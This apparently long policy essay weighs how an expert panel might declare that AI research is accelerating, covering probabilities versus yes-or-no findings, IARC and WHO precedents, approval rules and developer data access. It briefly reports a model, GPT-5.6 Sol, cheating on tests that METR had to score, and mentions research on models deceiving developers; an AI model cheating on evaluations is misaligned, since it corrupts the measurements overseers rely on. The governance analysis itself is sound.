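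Later critics looked for value judgements in how scientists produce the probability. Parker examines one such argument, by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Winsberg argues that climate modellers have put more effort into simulating temperature and drought than into quantities that matter less to people, and that these priorities affect the models' results and so the probabilities based on them. In his view, nobody can go back and correct for these choices, because the models contain decades of them, made by many people. Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates, because modellers often choose for practical reasons, such as already having code for one process and not another.

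Measuring AI progress involves similar choices, such as how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. A panel that used the resulting estimates would be relying on that choice, whether or not anyone had made it on ethical grounds.

Values can also enter when experts put their opinion into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. For example, an IPCC author who thinks a probability is "around 90%" has to choose between "likely" and "very likely". The evidence alone may not settle the choice, and the author may pick the term that seems less harmful if it turns out to be wrong.

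Philosophers who want advice to be free of value judgements reply that an expert can keep weakening a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. "We have not been able to rule out acceleration" can be as secure as "plutonium is toxic". They are right, but advisers who weaken a claim too far will end up with the developers' phrase "cannot rule out", which gives no idea how likely acceleration is.

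I find the case for probabilities persuasive because they make value judgements matter less, even if Rudner is right that they don't remove them entirely.

If a panel is undecided between 65% and 75% and publishes 70%, the choice of number matters only to governments with cost-loss ratios between 0.65 and 0.75. But a panel undecided between a yes and a no finding may change what every government does, depending on which it publishes.

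### What rounding loses

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated about a 30% chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts this episode before testing whether numbers carry more information than vaguer terms.

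The study used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters, all volunteers, gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of the band it fell in. With two bands, for example, every forecast became either 25% or 75%. They then calculated how much the rounding worsened the average Brier score, a measure of error.

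| Bands | Similar to | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, with narrow bands at the ends | the current US intelligence terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | an alternative US scale | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most accuracy from rounding because they were often right to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens has an error of 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. A few such questions can dominate an average, but even the median increase in superforecasters' error with two bands was 142%.

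Rounding to two bands increased error by 15% even for untrained people working alone, although some experts had expected rounding to help by restraining overconfident people.

A yes-or-no finding resembles the two-band case, so the study counts against using such a finding alone. It gives much less reason to reject a good verbal scale, since using the current American terms reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. It also gives a panel no reason to publish figures as precise as 71%. When the forecasters chose their own figures, they gave multiples of 5 or 10 about three-quarters of the time.

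But the forecasters made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues point out that the data can't show how precision affects forecasts over several years, and a declaration about AI might need a forecast of a year or two. The researchers also rounded the forecasters' numbers afterwards, and did not compare people who wrote numbers with people who wrote words.

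### When governments need to move together

The cost-loss rule assumes each government decides alone, but the benefit of acting often depends on whether others act too. Roulston and Smith mention that whether a person evacuates before a storm may depend on what the neighbours are doing.

Suppose two governments are each considering whether to make their AI developers accept inspections. Each gains £4 billion if both do so, but loses £6 billion if it acts alone, because its developers lose business to the other country's. If a government thinks the other will join in with probability $q$, its expected gain in billions of pounds is

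$$4q - 6(1-q),$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.6.

Suppose a panel announces a 70% chance of acceleration. Each of two governments privately thinks that 65% is enough to justify joint inspections, but neither knows the other's standard. If each thinks the other's standard is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%, it sees only a 40% chance that the announcement meets that standard. So both wait, although both would have been willing to inspect jointly.

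A yes-or-no finding can end the deadlock if both governments have promised beforehand to start inspections when the panel announces it. If each is 90% sure that the other will keep its promise, acting has an expected gain of £3 billion. The announcement creates what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each government knows about the finding, knows that the other knows, and so on. Neither has to wonder whether the other has noticed the finding or how it has interpreted it.

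Coordination in this example depends mostly on the promise. Two governments that had agreed to act at 70% could coordinate just as well on the percentage. A finding adds a single public event with a date, which ministers can explain to voters and companies can't easily claim to have misunderstood. A percentage that drifts from 66% to 71% over several months is much easier to overlook.

Laws also need a definite moment at which duties begin. A legislature could require developers to report every large training run within 30 days of a finding, and an official or a judge could then check whether the finding existed. California has a law that works this way. When the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer identifies a substance as a cause of cancer in people or animals, the state generally has to add it to an official list, and businesses then have to warn customers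 about it. If a law instead set a threshold of 80%, the parties would argue in court about whether the experts should have said 79% or 81%.

### Can anyone give a probability for something unprecedented?

Nobody has seen AI systems sharply accelerate their own development, so a probability such as 70% may look like a guess presented as a measurement. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace doubts about whether unique events can have probabilities back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They reply that people can still report how strongly they believe that, for example, Greece will leave the euro, and that governments already base decisions on such beliefs.

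The tournament also supports the use of numbers. Most of its questions were about events that had never happened in quite the same form, yet the detail in people's forecasts still carried information. A careful definition also makes it easier to find precedents. Forecasters have no useful precedent for "AI will transform the world," but if the claim is that the best score on a particular index will rise twice as fast over the next two years, they can look at how often similar trends have doubled in speed.

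The objection is stronger against long-range or extreme forecasts. The IPCC declined to assign a likelihood to a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and an AI panel should also be free to withhold a number. If its experts' estimates range from 5% to 95%, it should publish the spread, since a median of 50% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But the objection doesn't support a categorical finding, because experts who can't tell whether the probability is 20% or 80% don't know enough to announce that the threshold has been crossed.

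### Cancer groups and processed meat

IARC sorts substances and activities into groups according to how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer:

| Group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

The groups don't show how much cancer something causes. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning either, except that "probably" stands for stronger evidence.

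In October 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and sausages, in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. Newspapers reported that processed meat now ranked alongside smoking as a cause of cancer. The evidence that processed meat causes cancer was about as convincing as the evidence for smoking, but the danger was far smaller. IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would take a 5% lifetime risk to 5.9%. Smoking makes lung cancer at least 15 times as likely.

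IARC explained the difference when it announced the classification, but many people still misunderstood it. They wanted to know how dangerous bacon was, and its group in the classification was the only simple answer they had.

A system of classes for AI acceleration could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose a panel had excellent evidence that the doubling time for task length had fallen from 4.6 months to 4.4. It would have to put this tiny change in its top class. If it had weak evidence of a fall to one month, it might put that change in a low class, even though it would deserve much more attention. Any finding should therefore state the size of the change separately from the strength of the evidence.

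### The WHO's emergency declaration

The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. An expert committee advises on whether the event qualifies, and for most of the system's history the answer could only be yes or no.

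The WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Some members thought it was too early, given that the only options were to declare one or not. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January.

An intermediate level would have let the committee warn governments on 23 January without pretending to agree. It would also make a declaration a smaller step. In June 2019 the committee on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo advised against declaring an emergency, and its acting chair explained that a declaration might lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, with little benefit in return. The committee's answer about the outbreak thus depended partly on how people would react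 to that answer, as Rudner's argument predicts. Outsiders couldn't tell from the "no" how serious the experts thought the outbreak was.

If a declaration has extra levels, governments may wait for the highest one before acting. After the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, many did little until March, when the Director-General began calling the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal force under the regulations at the time. A yes-or-no statement coordinates governments only if they have already agreed how to respond to it.

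In 2024 the WHO's member states amended the regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one, instead of the intermediate level the committee had wanted. The change, which took effect in September 2025, gives the WHO a stronger term for the worst cases but doesn't help a committee that is only 40% sure an event is an emergency.

### A combined design

A panel can publish a probability at regular intervals and declare a finding when that probability passes a threshold made public in advance. Governments with low cost-loss ratios can act on the probability straight away, and the finding can trigger any joint action that governments have agreed on.

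The panel first needs a proposition that will turn out to be clearly true or false, with a measure, a date and rules for settling the answer. An invented statement, using the index of about 40 AI tests from the United Nations report, might read:

> We estimate a 70% probability that the best score on the index will rise by at least 60 points between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, with at least 25 points of the rise in each year. This would be about twice the rate recorded since April 2024. The middle half of our experts' estimates ran from 55% to 80%. We have medium confidence in this estimate, because several independent groups supplied test results but they disagree about how to score cheating. We have not yet declared that AI progress is accelerating. We will do so if our estimate is above 80% in two consecutive polls, eight weeks apart. We will use the version of the index published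 on 1 January 2027 and report the outcome by 31 March 2029.

The statement gives the size of the change, its probability and the strength of the evidence separately, which IARC's groups do not. The probability also provides the intermediate level that the WHO's committee lacked, since the panel can raise its estimate from 40% to 70% without declaring anything. Requiring 25 points in each year prevents one exceptional model from counting as a sustained rise.

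The 80% threshold fits the three governments in the earlier example. At an estimate of 70%, A and B should already be acting. Above 80%, acting is worthwhile for C too, so a joint measure makes sense for all three. Real governments would have to negotiate the threshold. They have a better claim to set it than the experts do, because it depends on a judgement about how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed warning.

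The example proposition doesn't show whether AI systems are causing the acceleration by doing AI research. Showing that would take evidence from inside the companies. The proposition also doesn't give the probability of a much faster rise. The panel could add a second proposition for that, such as a 5% chance of a rise of at least 120 points. A government that feared enormous losses from such a rise might find that 5% more important than the 70%.

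#### Polling the experts

The panel might poll 25 people, including AI researchers from outside the leading companies, economists, and forecasters with good records. Each would write a probability and the reasons for it before any discussion, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. They would then read one another's reasons without names, discuss them, and give a second estimate in private. The panel would publish the median and all 25 estimates. It should also report results by type of expert, because AI forecasting experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities for a threefold speed-up.

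Training would probably help. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to teams and gave some an hour of training in subjects such as base rates and common biases. Trained forecasters in teams had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.189 for untrained people working alone.

The tournament's winning project gave more weight to forecasts from members with better records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. The second step makes sense when members have different evidence, because several independent reasons to think something likely are stronger than one. AI experts mostly look at the same charts and test scores, so an AI panel should be wary of this step. The panel could start with a plain median and introduce weights once its members had track records. It could build those records by asking members every few months to forecast events due within six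 months, such as the index's score in June.

### Gaming, delay and false alarms

Companies could try to influence the measure. A developer that wanted to avoid inspections might keep its best model for internal use until the period ended, and one that wanted attention might train a model specifically for the tests. An index of 40 tests is harder to manipulate than a single test, and the panel could add some that nobody outside it has seen. Hidden models are a bigger problem because, unless companies have to share their internal results, the panel can measure only what they choose to release.

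Experts could also misstate their probabilities. A member who wanted the finding declared might say 99% while believing 60%. Using the median limits one person's influence, but a group can have more. If five of the 25 experts moved their estimates from below the median to the top, the median would become the original 18th-lowest estimate. In the sample statement, where the top quarter of estimates begins at 80%, that could raise the result from 70% to nearly 80%. Publishing every estimate would let outsiders spot a suspicious cluster at 99%, and scoring members later would embarrass those who had exaggerated, but neither would stop someone who thought the cause was worth the embarrassment.

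Governments might press the panel to keep its estimate just below the threshold for a declaration. If the panel published probabilities, the public could at least see an estimate stuck at 79%, and any government that considers action justified at 50% would have reason to act. Under a purely categorical system, the public would see only that the panel had not declared anything.

The two-poll rule guards against a declaration based on one unusual result, but it adds an eight-week delay. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.6 months, it grows by about a third in eight weeks. An emergency procedure could shorten the delay to one week when most of the panel asks for it. Waiting until the proposition is settled would delay the declaration until 2029, when the chance to prepare would be largely gone.

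False alarms are unavoidable. If a well-calibrated panel declares acceleration whenever it is just over 80% sure, nearly one declaration in five will be wrong. People may then stop listening, as Aesop's villagers did. Roulston and Smith worked out how this should affect the threshold for a warning. In their simplest model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who heed a warning equals the threshold $w$, so that 30% of people respond if the service issues warnings at 30%. For a precaution that costs almost nothing, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to

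$$w(1 - w^2).$$

The first factor is the share of people who respond. The second shrinks as the threshold rises, because the service warns of fewer of the events that happen. The benefit is greatest at $w = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, although under the cost-loss rule alone a warning would be justified at almost any probability. The UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify that threshold.

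This supports setting the threshold for a finding higher than the cost-loss ratio of the most worried government. But when the researchers modelled rare events and people with little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5%. A declaration of AI acceleration would be rare, and nobody has measured how governments would respond to a false one, so a panel can't use their model to decide whether 80% is a better threshold than 70%.

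Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters should never adjust a probability to allow for how people will react to it. If a declaration proved wrong, governments might reasonably raise the threshold for the next one to 85%, but experts who believe the probability is 70% should still report 70%.

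## Who should approve such a declaration?

If a panel declares acceleration when the probability of acceleration passes a published threshold, someone still needs to sign the declaration. The signatory would confirm that the panel followed its rules, settle the wording and take the blame if the declaration proved wrong. Governments do not have this job in either of the two international AI reports.

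### Sign-off at the two AI reports

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures for the first International AI Safety Report, gives the chair final authority over the content, "including wording in the final version". Each country at the Bletchley summit nominates an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair looks for consensus among these nominees and decides alone if they can't agree. Nominees who still object to the near-final version can only have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike IPCC delegates, they can't get a sentence deleted by holding out.

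These rules covered only the first report, and the document called for a review before any others. In October 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page still listed only one change, to the names on the advisory panel. In the second edition, which describes much the same arrangement, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the chair has "ultimate responsibility", that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the nominees gave "technical feedback only". The opening pages, which cover the contributors and the review process, mention no dissent. They list China and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated experts.

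The UN Panel's 40 members approve their own work. They serve in a personal capacity and claim "full discretion" over what they include. The General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution without a vote, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text that didn't establish how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. The Panel does not appear to have published any rules, so people outside it don't know how many members make a "broad consensus".

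The European Union regulation *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the expert panel that supports the AI Act to adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

The UN Panel can issue a long report without a voting rule, because a member who dislikes one sentence may still accept the rest. A declaration makes a single claim, so a member who doesn't endorse that claim can't endorse the declaration at all. The Panel would therefore need to decide in advance how many votes are needed to approve one.

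### A council that could overrule the experts

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving them a formal role. Their paper for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The experts, who could have no current ties to industry or government, would write an annual report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' text, or to approve the report if members couldn't reach consensus.

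If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27, so 26 or fewer governments could not weaken a sentence. But 14 could block the whole report, which would give them some power to bargain for softer wording. Morse and colleagues limit the damage by letting the experts' working groups publish preliminary drafts before the council votes. Everyone could then read much of what the experts found even if the council blocked the report.

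Accuracy is a bigger concern. IPCC delegates have to keep a summary consistent with the chapters, and the chapters' authors are there to object. Under the Oxford proposal, a council of 27 governments could overrule the experts and, for example, change an estimate of 70% to 50%. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they expect governments to publicise and use a report they have supported. They also chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report leaves little time for negotiation. The General Assembly created the Panel without such a council.

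### What a delay costs

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ during a delay of $T$ months. The UN Panel's range for $d$ is four to seven months.

| Delay | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, for a quick vote | about 0.1 | 1.05–1.08 |
| Four months, between meetings of the Oxford council | 0.6–1 | 1.5–2 |
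| One year, between UN reports | 1.7–3 | 3.3–8 |
| Seven years, for a long IPCC cycle | 12–21 | 4,096 to 2.1 million |

In the last row, a one-hour task would grow to about two working years at the slow rate and more than a thousand at the fast one. This is not a forecast, since few trends last for 21 doublings. But growth at these rates would make an IPCC-style cycle useless for this subject, because the evidence would describe a different technology by the time the report appeared.

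Even a yearly report can be badly out of date. If its authors stop collecting evidence four months before publication, that evidence is 16 months old when the next report comes out. By then, task length would have gone through 2.3 to 4 doublings, making it 5 to 16 times the reported figure.

Writing and review take up most of the IPCC's seven-year cycle, and the approval session lasts about a week. At the pace of a typical plenary, delegates could approve a 150-word declaration in less than an hour if they agreed on it. But they would be arguing about a single claim with expensive consequences, and the failure in Nairobi showed that five days may not be enough.

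The UN Panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, without waiting for its yearly report, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and had a report ready by July, so they can agree on a long text in about four months. A declaration based on a measure and a threshold they had already chosen should take much less time.

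### The developers have the data

A fast vote is of little use if the voters can't see the evidence. According to the United Nations report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also largely design the safety tests of their own models, and a developer might want either answer, whether to avoid inspections or to impress investors.

The best evidence so far comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers studied test results for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as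 before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica notes that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A panel could reasonably use these figures to support a finding about Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence for a finding about the whole industry.

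A panel of outsiders that measured only public models would probably have declared acceleration later, or not at all. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

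METR's readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Those are fair reasons for secrecy, but the redactions rule out anything like the IPCC's traceable accounts.

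The episode also shows why a developer shouldn't approve the wording of a finding about itself. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read and in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

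The public statement that Anthropic had not reached its early-warning threshold was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out that the estimate was uncertain and close to the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

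### Evaluators inside the companies

METR and Anthropic had arranged that assessment before the two leading developers made broader promises in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. These steps are voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on.

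Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) lists financial independence among the company's criteria. It also announces that Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. METR seems more independent, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though it does accept free use of the companies' models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,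 research group says* notes.

OpenAI's programme started badly. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

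On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

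Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better on publication than on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

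Critics focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo published support much of the magazine's objection.

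For a declaration of acceleration, the choice of topics matters more than any of these restrictions. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, so as of late November 2026, METR's work at Anthropic was the only published outside assessment of that question at either company.

Companies might cooperate more if the task were narrower. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific claims made by the developer. For example, each company could report its best internal model's score on an agreed index every three months, and an embedded evaluator could confirm it. This would reveal far less than explaining how the company achieved the score. A panel could use the scores to measure a rise, but not to determine its cause.

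### Five possible approvers

The table assumes an expert panel of 40 and a council of 40 states, the sizes of the UN Panel and the Oxford council.

| Approver | Speed | Accuracy | Ownership by governments | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chair | Days | Depends on one person | Low | Weak: one person to persuade |
| A vote of experts | Weeks | Good, if they see the data | Low | Good: 20 opponents needed to stop a majority |
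| Governments by consensus | Weeks to never | Stops exaggeration better than omission | Highest | Weak: one objector can hold it up |
| Governments by two-thirds | Up to four months | States can outvote experts | High, except among the outvoted | Fair: 14 opponents can stop it |
| Independent evaluators | Months | Closest view of the data, one company at a time | Lowest | Weak while companies control access |

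Having a chair approve the declaration is the fastest option, and it suits a report that reviews hundreds of studies, where someone has to settle disagreements. But it gives one person too much responsibility for a declaration that could cost companies billions. It would also add to an already fairly concentrated influence. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two of the Panel's other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. If both bodies declared acceleration, readers shouldn't count that as two independent confirmations.

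Evaluators know the most, but they are better suited to giving evidence than to approving the declaration. A developer that disliked their findings could refuse them access next time. Their science is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings in which researchers run them.

A vote of experts offers the best balance for the finding itself. Under the combined design, members would give their probabilities rather than vote on whether they liked the declaration. A simple majority would then confirm that the poll had followed the rules. Publishing the estimates without names would give members some protection from their governments and employers. The panel could add the names after the outcome was known, when it scored the forecasts.

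The UN Panel is the obvious candidate, since it has members from every UN region and no more than two from any country. But it synthesises existing research and has no power to demand a company's data. Its mandate also bars it from prescribing policy, so it could declare acceleration but not recommend inspections.

The General Assembly also confined the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel could still measure the many general-purpose models that both civilians and armed forces use, but it couldn't examine models that a defence ministry had built for itself, or a military programme that used AI to speed up AI research. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could move its fastest work into such a programme. The Panel should therefore word any declaration as a finding about civilian AI, and nobody should take the absence of a declaration as evidence about military AI.

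### Should the people who must act approve the finding?

If one vote settles both whether AI progress is accelerating and whether to restrict it, a government that opposes restrictions has a strong reason to dispute the acceleration. If the decisions are separate, it can accept the finding and still oppose restrictions on other grounds, such as cost or fear of a rival. Separating them also means experts don't have to consider how their answer will affect trade or share prices. The WHO's Ebola committee seems to have considered such effects.

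The objection to leaving governments out is that they ignore findings they didn't approve. Morse and colleagues designed their council with this worry in mind. It has some basis, since negotiators at the UN climate talks seldom question an IPCC summary their governments have approved. But approval doesn't guarantee action, as the American response to the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming showed.

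Governments could instead approve the rule in advance and leave the result to the experts. They would agree on the measure, the threshold, the voting procedure and what each of them would do after a declaration. At that stage nobody would know when the threshold would be crossed or which companies would be ahead, so governments would have less reason to haggle over the wording. A two-thirds vote like the Oxford council's would suit this decision, because a few months' delay does little harm this early. Any government could publish a signed dissent beside a declaration, as nominees can in the International AI Safety Report, but couldn't delay the declaration itself.

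Countries agreed the rules of the WHO's emergency system beforehand, and the Director-General can declare an emergency without their approval. But the slow response to the January 2020 declaration suggests that a similar agreement on AI would have to attach specific duties to a declaration, such as admitting inspectors within 30 days, though governments could still fail to carry them out.

The American and Chinese governments matter far more than the others. According to the United Nations, American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models released in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. A council of 40 states could adopt a rule by 38 votes to 2, with the United States and China opposed, and still have no way to inspect the institutions that produced nearly nine-tenths of those models.
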